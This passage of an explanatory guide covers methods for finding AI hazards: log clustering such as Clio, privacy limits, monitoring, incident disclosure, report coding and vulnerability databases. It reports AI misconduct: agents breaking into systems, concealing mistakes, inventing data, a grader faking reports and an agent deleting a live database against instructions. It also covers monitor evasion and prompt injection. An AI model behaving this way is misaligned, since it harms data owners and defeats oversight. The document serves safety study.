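5. **Inspect.** Analysts browse the result as a map or a tree. They can colour the clusters by another attribute, such as the share of requests that Claude refused, and look more closely at the odd ones.

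Running all this on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

The team tested Clio on 19,476 artificial chats in several languages. It generated them from broad categories down to individual conversations, so it knew the correct category for each chat. Clio recovered the broad categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. This is good evidence that Clio can describe what a large set of conversations is about, but much weaker evidence that it can find hazards. A dangerous reply may take up three sentences of a long conversation about homework. Most serious hazards also affect a share of conversations far smaller than the 6% error rate.

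Clio has nevertheless revealed misuse that someone reading conversations one at a time would have missed. In one cluster, users of many accounts had asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Each request was innocent on its own, but the accounts turned out to be a coordinated network, and Anthropic removed them. The company also ran Clio after giving Claude the ability to operate a computer, because it doubted that it had foreseen everything that could go wrong.

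The published usage figures cover only individual customers on the free and Pro plans, not business customers or products that other companies build on Claude. If most conversations about self-harm take place in another firm's companion app, the figures will miss most of them.

Clio normally groups conversations by subject, so an analyst has to work out which clusters involve a failure. Sheahan's method, which OpenAI uses on ChatGPT logs, starts from users' reactions. Reasoning models look for conversations in which the user grows more upset or frustrated, then judge whether ChatGPT did something wrong that could have caused it. The models quote evidence for their diagnoses, which software then clusters. Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain a breach of the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave.

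If breaches are twice as common in conversations where the user's mood worsens, it is useful to read those conversations first, but reading only those could miss most breaches. Suppose moods worsen in 10% of conversations. Those conversations then contain only 18% of all breaches. The rest occur where the user's mood doesn't worsen, and they may include some of the worst, such as a chatbot flattering a delighted user into a delusion.

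The AI judges detected known differences between GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 from the conversations alone. On a test set graded by human experts, newer judges rated severity more accurately and found more of the real problems. If a company switches to a better judge, it can therefore find more failures even though its chatbot hasn't changed. A company studying trends should also run the new judge on a sample of old logs.

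Another recent method, LASER, combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to select the conversations most useful for safety evaluation, which OpenAI says makes evaluation more efficient. Targeted sampling should find more hazards per conversation read, but it distorts their measured rate. If 5% of the selected conversations contain a dangerous reply, the share in ordinary use could be a thousand times lower. To estimate that share, the analyst has to know each conversation's chance of selection and use it to weight the results.

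### What privacy rules hide

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, affairs and legal troubles, so companies can't simply publish their logs. Anthropic's Clio has four safeguards. It instructs models to leave out private details when they summarise conversations, and again when they summarise clusters of conversations. It also discards any cluster with too few conversations or accounts, and a final model removes cluster summaries that still contain private information. Anthropic's definition of "private" includes details that could identify a small group, such as a village of 100 people. Anthropic audited 5,000 conversations and found no private information in the final clusters.

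The minimum size can remove the hazard an investigator is looking for. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how to extract private information from systems like Clio, gives 50 chats as an example of a cut-off. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 contains a particular dangerous reply. A sample of a million conversations would hold about ten cases, too few to keep. A sample of ten million would hold about 100 and cost less than $5,000 to process at the price Anthropic gives. But if the hazard affects only 20 people, a bigger sample may not help, because the rule also requires a minimum number of accounts.

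Rare cases can disappear even earlier, because k-means puts every conversation into some cluster. Ten conversations about a dangerous drug combination may end up among thousands of others under the title "health questions". Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio groups rare topics poorly and that broad labels can hide important topics.

When Anthropic uses Clio to search for misuse, it switches off the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check, and a few authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. Outsiders see only the filtered results. Tamkin and colleagues still call Clio "not useful" for rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse, because it looks for patterns across many conversations.

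Publishing more detail can expose personal information. In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) planted "canaries", such as invented email addresses and phone numbers, in about 60% of 3,000 artificial conversations. Software then clustered the conversations and wrote summaries that quoted a few of them. Of the 52 clusters that contained canaries, 50 leaked at least one. Only 51 of the 1,835 canaries leaked, but with real data each leak could have revealed someone's email address alongside the problem they had asked about.

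Mehta then set a minimum of 25 conversations per cluster and had software redact anything that looked like an identifier. The test found no leaks, but the number of published clusters fell from 54 to 32. It could have missed other leaks, because the redaction software searched for patterns that matched the canaries and the test counted only exact copies. Neither would have caught a phrase such as "the only midwife on the island". Mehta also applied both safeguards together, so the experiment can't show whether redaction alone would have stopped the leaks and kept the 22 lost clusters. The experiment also didn't test Clio, which summarises conversations instead of quoting them.

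*Urania* (2025) offers a formal guarantee, called differential privacy, which limits how much any one conversation can affect what the company publishes. In its simplest form, if D and D′ are two sets of logs that differ by one conversation, then for every set of possible results R:

P(result from D is in R) ≤ e^ε × P(result from D′ is in R)

A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger privacy. At ε = 0.1, for example, adding one conversation can make any result at most about 11% more likely. Urania provides its guarantee by publishing only keywords that several conversations share. A small ε also means that the result can't reliably reveal a hazard that occurred in a single conversation, because one conversation can hardly change the result.

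Authorised staff therefore need to search for rare hazards in unfiltered logs. They could then publish a general description of each hazard with a rough count, and state how many conversations the discarded clusters contained.

### Alerts and complaints

Companies also monitor their systems continuously. Sidhu and colleagues describe layered software in which fast classifiers screen messages as they arrive, slower and more thorough ones examine whatever the fast ones flag, and other monitors periodically check stored logs. The alerts point staff to particular conversations, but there can be more alerts than staff can check.

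The number of alerts is also a poor measure of how many hazard events occurred. Anthropic had a Claude model rate how concerning conversations were, and compared the average rating in each Clio cluster with the share of conversations its safety classifiers had flagged. The two measures were broadly consistent, with a correlation of 0.71. But the classifiers flagged only 31% of conversations in a cluster of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes, and often missed sexually explicit text when the user had asked for a translation. They also flagged harmless job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. Anthropic's comparison treated the model's ratings as correct, so it could not reveal anything both the model and the classifiers missed. Before counting alerts, an analyst should have people check a random sample of flagged and unflagged conversations.

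Monitors also miss plainer technical failures. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) analysed Microsoft's internal incident files from June 2020 to February 2024. Engineers and customers, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. False alarms made up 11.0% of the monitors' alerts on AI services, compared with 3.8% elsewhere. The gap is partly because 45.9% of the AI services were still in development or preview, and engineers had adapted many of the monitors from other kinds of service.

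These "incidents" are mostly breakdowns, and few would count as incidents if the term meant harm to people. Of the serious ones that Chen and colleagues studied closely, about half involved slow or failing service, and only 14.5% involved bad output. Users often reported the bad output themselves. A monitor that checks for errors and delays won't detect a dangerous reply that a chatbot delivers promptly. The 38.3% excludes problems that neither people nor monitors detected, so it doesn't measure how much monitors miss in total.

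Complaints and support tickets come from people who have seen the consequences. The fault in the Excel macro was discovered only because the user ran it, lost the data and reported it. But complaints, like news reports, depend on somebody noticing the harm and connecting it with AI. A user who has come to depend on a chatbot may complain when the company withdraws it, but may never complain about the dependence itself. A job applicant rejected by an automated system may not know that the system exists.

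People who complain can also be wrong about the cause. Microsoft's engineers transferred 14.3% of human-reported AI incidents to a different team, compared with about 9% of those that monitors found. Customers' own mistakes caused 14.1% of the serious incidents.

Complaints are most useful for deciding what to look for in the logs. Ten complaints about a chatbot deleting spreadsheet rows would justify searching the logs for every conversation in which it wrote code to delete data. The search would find more failures, and also cases where the code worked, which complaints don't record.

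### How long cases stay inside a company

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI later opened a public page for cases of *misalignment*, in which a model disregards instructions or does something its developer would not have wanted. The page listed 19 cases by 16 October, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). In some of them, agents concealed mistakes, invented data or got into systems without permission. Most of the cases happened in May or June. The four most recently added cases all happened in June, but OpenAI learned of three of them only in August or September.

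Staff first have to find a case, and the company then has to publish it. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September, mainly addresses the time to publication. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) gives the deadlines as six business days for a case that is ready to disclose, 12 for one that needs a minor investigation, and longer for complex cases, which generally involve other organisations. Such deadlines could not have led to earlier disclosure of a June case that nobody found until September. An investigator should therefore record when each case happened, when the company discovered it and when it published it. These dates can be uncertain. Forlini puts the earliest of the 19 cases in January, while Fried and Sabin trace one of the first six back to the previous October.

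The concentration in May and June is weak evidence that agents behaved worse in those months, because staff may have searched those logs more thoroughly. OpenAI also says it has since extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations, so some earlier activity must have gone unmonitored.

Constantin (2026) points out in *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* that the first six cases all involved unreleased models or training runs. These cases can reveal a hazard before a model reaches the public, but they can't show how often ChatGPT users encounter it.

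Companies are examining far more episodes than they have published. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, cites unnamed sources who say that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands. Dividing 19 by that number would not give a reporting rate, because the larger figure covers two companies and includes failed attempts and tests that staff had designed to provoke misbehaviour. Most of the episodes caused no known harm.

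### Who gets to look

Most researchers can use only the few collections of chat logs that are public. Tamkin and colleagues compared two of them, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, with Claude's traffic. WildChat contained many requests for image-generator prompts, and LMSYS-Chat-1M had more conversations in which people tested what a model could or would do. A hazard rate estimated from either collection could therefore differ greatly from the rate on a commercial chatbot.

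A company that analyses its own logs has a conflict of interest. It chooses which conversations to include, what counts as a failure and whether to publish. Tamkin and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, concede that competition discourages providers from releasing usage data even when the public would benefit. At OpenAI, any employee can flag a case and, if overruled, take it to senior leadership, but the decision stays within the company. OpenAI also writes the Model Spec, so counting breaches of it misses any harm it permits. Sheahan's approach partly remedies this, because users' reactions can reveal problems that the rules don't cover.

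Automated analysis still needs independent checks. In the most recent of OpenAI's 19 cases, the misbehaving model was itself a grader that tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings from an evaluation.

A few outside evaluators have had closer access. An employee of METR, which evaluates AI models, and an employee of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring of agents and found several new weaknesses. METR also reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, on misalignment in high-stakes settings and on the risks of automated research and development. Such access still depends largely on the company's consent.

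An investigator without access to a company's logs can ask which users and products the company left out of its sample, below what size it discarded clusters of conversations, and how many of the software's classifications a person checked. Testing the company's search for hazards directly would be better still. An outsider could insert 100 invented conversations containing a known hazard into the logs, without telling the analysts which ones they are. If the search finds 60, the company's count probably covers about 60% of the real cases, provided the invented ones are no easier to spot.

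## Turning reports into a list of hazards

Incident records, such as the 9,001 that Allmendinger and colleagues assembled, describe events involving particular companies and people. To get a list of hazards from them, an investigator has to work out which events involve the same source of harm. The first step is *coding*, in which a person or a program reads each report and labels it.

### Fixed codebooks and new categories

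Coders can apply a codebook written beforehand or build categories from the reports. Allmendinger and colleagues wrote their codebook first, using the 24 risk types of the MIT AI Risk Repository, and coders choose exactly one type for each incident. Written rules decide ambiguous cases. For example, if a chatbot's false answer misled someone, the label is "false or misleading information", but if a scammer used AI to deceive a particular victim, the label is fraud. Because every coder follows the same rules, investigators can compare results across years or companies, and others can repeat the count.

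Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, built categories from the reports. Researchers at CSET had studied more than 200 incidents from the AIID and traced the chain of events in each from deployment to harm. Hoffmann found six recurring patterns in those chains. Three involve intent: systems built to do harm, misuse of other systems, and attacks on AI systems. The other three are AI failures, failures of human oversight, and "integration harm", in which a system works as intended but does damage where it is used. Amazon's search engine, for instance, was meant to promote popular and relevant products, and in doing so it ranked products with vaccine misinformation above accurate ones.

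The original incidents were not a random sample, and the database had grown by more than half since the work began. Hoffmann therefore sorted 200 randomly chosen incidents into the six categories to check that they still applied. This was a sensible check, but it can't show whether another reader would have come up with the same six categories.

A fixed codebook can't reveal a hazard it has no label for. Suppose several chatbots start confirming their users' delusions. One coder might file such a case under "false or misleading information" and another under "overreliance and unsafe use". Both choices are defensible, but the cases would be scattered among hundreds of others, and nobody looking at the totals would notice that they are alike.

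*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much a fixed list can miss, although it covers responses to incidents instead of hazards. The team started with an MIT taxonomy of 23 kinds of safety measure, compiled from 13 published frameworks. A language model then extracted the responses to each incident from news articles and drafted categories from them. Comparing these drafts with the taxonomy showed that it had no separate category for lawsuits, fines, compensation or a company's flat denial. The team added nine subcategories, which received between 37% and 42% of all labels, depending on the database. The exact share means little, because some of the new subcategories overlap with old ones and journalists like to report lawsuits, but it is large for responses that the original taxonomy had left out or merged with others.

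Most investigators will need both new categories, which suit an unfamiliar kind of system, and a fixed codebook for counting. They can build the categories from a random sample of a few hundred reports, write them up as a codebook, and apply it to the rest. The codebook should include an "other" label that requires a short description, and someone should read those descriptions regularly. If the descriptions lead to a new label, coders have to go back over the old reports as well, or the hazard will seem to have first appeared when the label was added.

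### Labels for causes and labels for harms

Some labels describe why an incident happened, and others describe the harm that resulted. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) sets out the Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy, which covers causes. It has one set of labels for what the system was meant to do (such as translation), one for how it worked (such as a particular type of neural network), and one for the technical failure (such as "distributional bias"). Coders can add new labels as reports require.

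News reports nearly always reveal a system's goal but rarely its technical fault. Coders so start with the goal and look up earlier incidents involving systems with the same goal, to see which methods those systems used and how they failed. With help from technical experts, they then work out the likely method and failure. They mark each label "known" if they are nearly certain of it, or "potential" if it is only more likely than not.

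The first 41 incidents had an average of 3.8 failure causes each, and 51% of all labels were marked only as "potential". An investigator should keep that mark in every later count. The method can also reinforce guesses, because coders look up similar cases. If one coder guesses that distributional bias caused a translation error, the next will see that guess and may be more inclined to make it again. After ten such cases, distributional bias could look like a well-established cause even though nobody has confirmed it.

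CSET's definition of harm has four elements, according to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*: an entity that experienced a harm, a harmful event or issue, an AI system, and a direct link between the harm and the system's behaviour. Two annotators classify each incident independently. Not every incident in the database meets the definition; of the 43 classified incidents that involved differential treatment by race, for example, 37 did.

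MIT's seven domains and 24 risk types mix harms, such as "unfair discrimination", with uses of AI, such as "fraud", and system faults, such as "lack of capability or robustness". Mylius (2025) notes in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* that none of the types is specifically for death, injury or financial loss.

A hazard description needs to be more specific than a label from either scheme. In 2018 a machine in an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent, and 24 workers went to hospital. In 2023 Snapchat's chatbot, My AI, posted a meaningless two-toned image that some users mistook for a photo of their own wall or ceiling. Allmendinger and colleagues give both incidents the same risk type, "lack of capability or robustness". Labelling them by harm would separate them, but it would group the warehouse incident with all other physical injuries, including those from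 car crashes. A warehouse manager couldn't learn from either label to look for machines that can pierce a pressurised container near people.

### From a report to a hazard statement

A usable entry on the list describes the system, what it did, the conditions that mattered and the consequence. It also separates what the sources report from what the investigator has inferred.

Hoffmann describes a case from the United Kingdom, where immigrants could prove their English by passing a test run by the organisation ETS. To catch people who sat the test for others, ETS used software that looked for the same voice on several recordings. Two staff reviewers had to agree before a flagged result became invalid. The software flagged 97% of recordings. The reviewers classed more than half of these as invalid and the rest as questionable, and the government cancelled thousands of visas and began deportations.

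| Part | Entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| System | Voice-recognition software that screens for cheating, with two human reviewers | Reported |
| Behaviour | It flags 97% of recordings | Reported |
| Condition | Reviewers trust the software too much, and nobody questions the overall share of flags | Inferred |
| Consequence | People lose their visas and face deportation | Reported |
| Error | Many of them had not cheated | Inferred from the implausible share of flags |

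The investigator can now write a hazard statement:

Software that screens people for cheating may flag far too many of them. If reviewers defer to the software, an authority that relies on the reviewers' verdicts may punish innocent people.

The condition is the least certain part. Hoffmann thinks it likely that the reviewers were influenced by automation bias, the tendency to regard a machine's output as more objective than it is, and by anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. But it is unclear whether they were experts or had any training in comparing voices, so lack of skill might explain their decisions instead. An experiment could help separate these explanations. If reviewers judged the same recordings with and without the software's verdict, a large difference would suggest that they deferred to the software. Until such an experiment is done, the condition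 is a suspected vulnerability and should be marked "potential".

It is hard to believe that 97% of people cheated on the test, so the software was almost certainly wrong very often. But that doesn't show how many of the accused were innocent, or which ones.

The statement leaves out ETS, English tests and visas because the same thing could happen elsewhere. How far to generalise is a matter of judgement, but prevention is a good guide. Hoffmann separates systems built to do harm from systems that people misuse because different people would have to prevent each, even though outsiders often can't tell the two apart. By the same reasoning, two incidents belong under one hazard if the same measure would prevent both. Suppose a benefits office uses software that flags most claimants as fraudsters, and its clerks approve the flags. An alarm for an implausible share of flags would help there as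 well as at ETS, so the cases belong together. Some cars with driver assistance have handed control back to the driver less than a second before a crash. Hoffmann also counts this as a failure of human oversight, but it should be a separate hazard because preventing it requires an earlier warning to the driver.

### Coding with language models

Labelling thousands of reports this way would take a team of people years, so investigators increasingly use language models. Allmendinger and colleagues gave their codebook to Claude Opus 5.5, which read each incident's record and the articles it cited. For every label, the model had to supply an explanation and a word-for-word quotation from these sources, and the label was void if the quotation didn't appear in them. If no passage supported an answer, the model had to write "unknown" instead of relying on general knowledge. In the bear repellent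 case, for example, it recorded Amazon as the company using the machine and left the maker unknown. A smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, independently coded a fixed 10% sample, and the researchers settled disagreements by hand. A person also coded 100 incidents for comparison.

The quotation rule is worth copying because a text search can catch invented evidence, though not a real quotation that the model has misinterpreted. Popchanovska and colleagues used another model to compare 375 extracted statements with the original articles, and it rated 87% as faithful. Most of the others had dropped a hedge or an attribution, so a company's claim to have taken a measure could be recorded as fact. Errors were concentrated in articles that were not in English, so a list of hazards from such data will be least reliable for the countries that English-language databases already cover worst.

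### Kappa

The usual measure of agreement between two coders is Cohen's kappa. Simple percentages are misleading, because two coders who both answer "no" nearly all the time will agree on most reports by luck. Kappa corrects for this:

κ = (P₀ − Pₑ) ÷ (1 − Pₑ)

P₀ is the share of reports on which the coders agree, and Pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each coder uses each label.

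Suppose two coders read 100 reports and decide whether each involves a chatbot that encouraged self-harm. Each coder says yes to 20 reports. They both say yes to 15 and both say no to 75, so they agree on 90 of the 100 and P₀ is 0.90. By chance, they would both say yes to 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of reports and both say no to 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, so Pₑ is 0.68. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69.

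Now suppose the hazard is rarer. Each coder says yes to only six reports, and they both say yes to just one. They both say no to 89, so they still agree on 90% of the reports. But chance agreement is now 0.887, and kappa falls to 0.11. The 90% agreement doesn't show that the coders have hardly any shared idea of what the hazard looks like.

Allmendinger and colleagues report a kappa of 0.92 between Claude Opus 5.5 and the human coder across all labels on the 100 incidents. Between the two models, over three runs, kappa was 0.88 to 0.90 for the risk type but only 0.66 to 0.84 for the deployer, the organisation using the system. By a common convention, a kappa between 0.61 and 0.80 is "substantial" agreement and anything higher is "almost perfect". The lower agreement on the deployer matters for calculating incident rates, because an investigator who has the wrong deployer will look for exposure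 figures for the wrong organisation.

Average agreement can hide labels that coders apply inconsistently. In the study by Popchanovska and colleagues, two human coders reached an overall kappa of 0.76, but only 0.17 for one rare category. The team could measure this only because it had deliberately chosen a sample that included even rare categories. An investigator building a hazard list should sample the same way and publish kappa for each label, since rare hazards are often the most important.

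### When two models agree

High agreement doesn't show that the labels are correct. The two models that coded the incidents for Allmendinger and colleagues come from the same company and were probably trained on much of the same text, so they may misapply a rule in the same way. If both labelled every chatbot that failed to discourage a suicide as "toxic content" when the codebook's author meant "unsafe use", their kappa for those labels would be perfect even though every label was wrong.

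Models from different companies can also misapply the same rule. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which eight models rated incidents by the four risk levels of the EU AI Act. Four of the models, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed with human experts less than chance would predict. The pilot covered only ten incidents, so the scores are rough, but any one of these four models would have been a poor check on another.

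Comparing the model with people is better, provided they read the original reports without seeing the model's labels. Popchanovska and colleagues found that their model agreed with each of two human coders (0.84 and 0.88) more closely than the coders agreed with each other. But the coders never saw the articles. They labelled lists of actions that the model had already extracted, so they could not have noticed anything it had left out. Cases in which a court or an investigator later established the facts are more useful still, because the model can be checked against those facts instead of another reader's opinion.

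### The MIT AI Incident Tracker

The MIT AI Incident Tracker, a public website, uses this kind of coding. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, it has classified 1,600 incidents from the AIID. Mylius, who developed it, describes two steps. A language model first summarises the reports, identifies the harms and assigns the MIT risk types. It then rates the severity of each harm from a structured list rather than from the reports, because journalists' commentary had led to wrong ratings. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* lists 13 categories of harm, such as physical and psychological harm, each with five levels from negligible to catastrophic.

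The tracker is useful for finding cases. Someone compiling hazards for a school could look up every incident with serious psychological harm and read the reports. It is much less suitable for measuring trends, and its makers call the patterns in it only indicative. Its data come from the AIID, which depends on voluntary reports. It rates incidents individually, so it misses harms that build up over many events, such as job losses. An incident can count under several harms, and "negligible" includes incidents with no reported harm of that type, so adding up the categories gives a meaningless total.

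The severity ratings are also uncertain. In 2025 Mylius estimated from spot checks that about 20% of incidents had a rating one or two levels away from a human's. In the 2026 pilot, two experts rated the same ten incidents, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative measured their agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The experts' kappa for severity was only 0.31. Several models did at least as well against the labels that the experts agreed on after discussion, but 0.31 is a low standard to match. The experts' low agreement suggests that the scale needs clearer rules.

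For the EU risk levels, the team added clarifications to the instructions until one model, Claude Opus 4.6, matched the human level of agreement. The team tested these clarifications on the same ten incidents it had used to find the problems, so the improvement may not carry over to new incidents. It plans a larger study and will set aside some incidents for later checks.

### Applying the list to a new system

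A developer or buyer wants to know which hazards apply to a particular system. *RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) introduces a tool that drafts a list of them. It uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant documents and a language model then writes an answer based on them.

The documents came from the AIID, which had 649 incidents at the time, and from Hugging Face, where developers publish a "model card" describing each model. Only 14% of about 461,000 cards had a section on risks, and 96% of those sections were exact copies of another card's, which left 2,672 unique ones. These sections list what developers thought might go wrong, so this part of the data is a form of expert listing.

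RiskRAG drafts a report in four steps.

1. **Retrieve.** The software compares the new model's description with the cards and incidents, and picks out the most similar ones.
2. **Rewrite.** A language model, GPT-4o, turns their contents into short statements that begin with a verb, such as "underperforms on non-English languages". It drops or adapts those that don't fit the new model.
3. **Map to uses.** Another tool suggests realistic uses for the model. RiskRAG keeps the four most likely and matches each risk to the uses it could affect.
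4. **Rank.** Risks that affect more of these uses move up the list, and so do risks taken from real incidents.

It also retrieves possible safeguards from the cards and attaches them to the risks.

The paper presents its simple ranking as a first attempt. The ranking does not account for how severe a risk is or how many people it could affect. A chatbot's habit of giving clumsy summaries could rank above encouraging self-harm, because clumsy summaries could matter in all four uses while encouraging self-harm might matter in only one. The preference for real incidents would probably move self-harm back up, but it would not raise an equally dangerous hazard that no journalist had covered. A clinic should therefore use the output to decide which hazards to examine, then rank them itself.

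To test the retrieval, the team had the tool list risks for 215 popular models and compared the results with the models' own cards. Given ten similar cards, the version the team chose found 75% of the risks on the models' own cards, but only 20% of the risks it listed matched any on them. Even good cards are incomplete, and many of the extra risks seemed relevant when the team read the output for ten models. The test shows that the tool can reproduce much of what developers write down, but not whether those risks are real or which risks both the tool and the developers missed.

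Two user studies followed. In the first, 50 developers read a RiskRAG report and an ordinary card, and wrote an email based on one of them, asking a manager to approve a model for screening job applicants. Most (74%) preferred the RiskRAG report. As a group, they rated it higher for its range of risks and its safeguards, but not significantly higher for its relevance to the task, even though RiskRAG is meant to match risks to uses.

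In the second study, 115 developers, designers and media professionals each chose between two models and explained their choice, once with a RiskRAG report and once with ordinary cards. Judges rated the developers' and designers' explanations significantly higher when they had used RiskRAG. The developers and media professionals became less confident after reading about risks, but the drop was not significantly larger with RiskRAG than with the cards.

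Rao and colleagues picked pairs of models with similar strengths and risks so that neither was the right answer. The study could therefore measure how well people argued, but not whether they chose the safer model. Nobody followed a real product to see whether the listed hazards occurred or whether the report prevented any harm. The tool also makes mistakes. It warned that one model might create misleading images, although the model could only describe images.

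## Finding technical weaknesses in AI systems

Once investigators have a list of hazards, they can look for technical weaknesses, the features of a system that make each hazard more likely or more harmful. Testers can find these weaknesses before anyone is harmed. If a chatbot's safeguards stop working after a hundred messages, a tester can find that out in an afternoon, before any user in distress has written that much. Unlike an incident, a weakness has no date or victim, and it lasts until somebody fixes it. McGregor (2026), in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, recalls that the AI Incident Database settled on the word "incidents" partly because vulnerabilities and hazards are "not event-y". Investigators looking for weaknesses therefore need other sources besides incident reports.

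Searches of those sources should use both "hazard" and "vulnerability". *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines both terms as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident, but safety engineers commonly use "hazard" and security professionals use "vulnerability".

### Software vulnerability lists

The American non-profit MITRE maintains the main catalogue of software flaws, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). Each entry gives a flaw a unique number and a description. The CVE Program also recommends recording the settings in which the flaw matters and whether an attacker must log in first. These entries are useful for the ordinary software around a model, such as the program that loads it or passes its commands to a database.

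They are much less useful for the model's behaviour. As NVIDIA explains, CVE policy counts a weakness only if it violates confidentiality, integrity or availability, which roughly means that someone can read data, alter it or put the system out of action. A chatbot can encourage self-harm without any of these happening. Programmers can usually trace an ordinary flaw to particular lines of code and patch it, but the chatbot's fault has no clear location. A dangerous reply may appear once in a thousand attempts, and retraining may make it rarer without ruling it out.

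Companies' own rules add to the gaps in the CVE catalogue. In its CVE policy, OpenAI (2025) excludes hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its safety rules), and asks people to report them elsewhere. It also generally does not assign CVE numbers to faults on its own servers, where ChatGPT runs. A search of the catalogue could therefore find almost nothing about ChatGPT, even if it had serious faults.

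The Common Weakness Enumeration, a related catalogue of weakness types, now has an entry for prompt injection, in which hostile instructions in a text redirect the model reading it. But the number of entries in any such list depends on how hard people search. According to the CVE Program (2026), AI is increasing the volume of reports, and participants at its July forum stressed that more vulnerabilities do not automatically mean greater risk.

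### AI databases and bug bounties

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) accepts reports of flaws in how AI systems behave. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an AVID report about a model that judges whether a text is positive or negative. The model gave biased ratings to a neutral sentence about the country where a film was made. The report has a number, a description, a link to the model, a risk category (bias) and a stage in the system's life (deployment). It doesn't record how many people used the model or whether the bias hurt anyone.

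AVID is also very small. *SoK* (May, Krüger and Leich, 2024) counted 48 entries in January 2024, when AIAAIC had 1,294. About two years later, Krawczyk and colleagues found 40 vulnerabilities and 10 reports on AVID's website. So if AVID doesn't list a weakness for a system, that is no evidence that the system is free of it.

MITRE ATLAS is a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Its case studies break down each attack into phases, such as reconnaissance, initial access and data theft, and list the technique used in each phase. This helps defenders see where the attack could have been stopped. But ATLAS is about adversaries, so it doesn't suit failures without an attacker, such as safeguards that weaken during a long conversation with a lonely user.

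Bug bounties are programmes in which companies pay outsiders to report flaws. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied the policies of 264 AI vendors. They found that 40% ran a bounty and 36% had no public reporting channel at all. Only 18% mentioned AI risks. Where policies took a position on a type of flaw, they treated it very differently depending on how closely it resembled an ordinary security problem:

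| Type of flaw | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Vendors gave several reasons for the exclusions. Meta excluded problems that testers can't consistently reproduce, and OpenAI said it can't fix some problems directly. Google pointed out that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. That reason makes sense for protecting other customers' data, but not for protecting a suicidal user, who is harmed in their own session. Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database and found that most incidents concerned content safety, while vendors concentrated on technical flaws. Bounty reports are therefore likely to be scarcest for the hazards that are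 most common in public incident records.

Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers publish the flaw reports they receive or share them with competitors, even when rival models could have the same flaw. Among the 12 reporting systems they compared, the ATLAS form had 53 fields and OpenAI's bounty form had seven. Most systems asked only for the model's name or left further details to free text. To reproduce a flaw, a developer also needs to know the model's version and whether the user reached the model through a website, another company's product or a direct connection. Longpre and colleagues built a form, FLARE-AI, that collects these details and can send one report to several organisations. One of its first questions is whether the flaw has already caused harm.

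### The Agent Incident Registry

Records of agent failures need more detail, because these failures depend on the agent's permissions as well as on the model. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes a catalogue of 487 public cases up to 5 September 2026. The team gathered 602 candidates from 17 kinds of source, including the AI Incident Database, CVE and security researchers' publications, and merged 115 duplicates.

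Every record needs a source and a word-for-word quotation. It also has fields for the mechanism:

- the part of the system involved, such as a coding agent or a memory store
- what set off the event
- whether the agent itself acted, or a person acted on its output
- how independently the agent was working
- which safeguards were in place and whether they held

Coders mark a field as unknown if the source doesn't settle it. They also link records to the Agentic Top 10, a list of agent weaknesses from the security organisation OWASP, with categories such as "Tool Misuse and Exploitation" and "Cascading Failures". The 451 records that the list covers have an average of 2.1 categories each. Rules assigned many of the categories automatically, so Kumar and colleagues advise against using the totals to rank weaknesses.

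The registry keeps harm separate from proof that harm is possible. In one record, a coding agent at the software company Replit reportedly deleted a live database despite instructions not to make changes. In another, researchers showed that an email could make Microsoft's Copilot leak data, but nobody documented a customer who had lost any. How a case became public almost determines which kind it is:

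| How the case became public | Records | Records with actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Report of a flaw to the vendor | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

The overall share of records with harm, 38%, therefore reflects the mix of sources, not the danger of agents. This mix also distorts the comparison between assistants and fully autonomous agents. Among generative systems in which the agent acted, harm occurred in 8% of records about assistants and 54% of those about fully autonomous agents. But only seven of the 83 assistant records came from real attacks or failures, compared with 33 of the 59 records about autonomous agents. Within those real cases, the shares with harm were similar: six of seven for assistants and 30 of 33 for autonomous agents.

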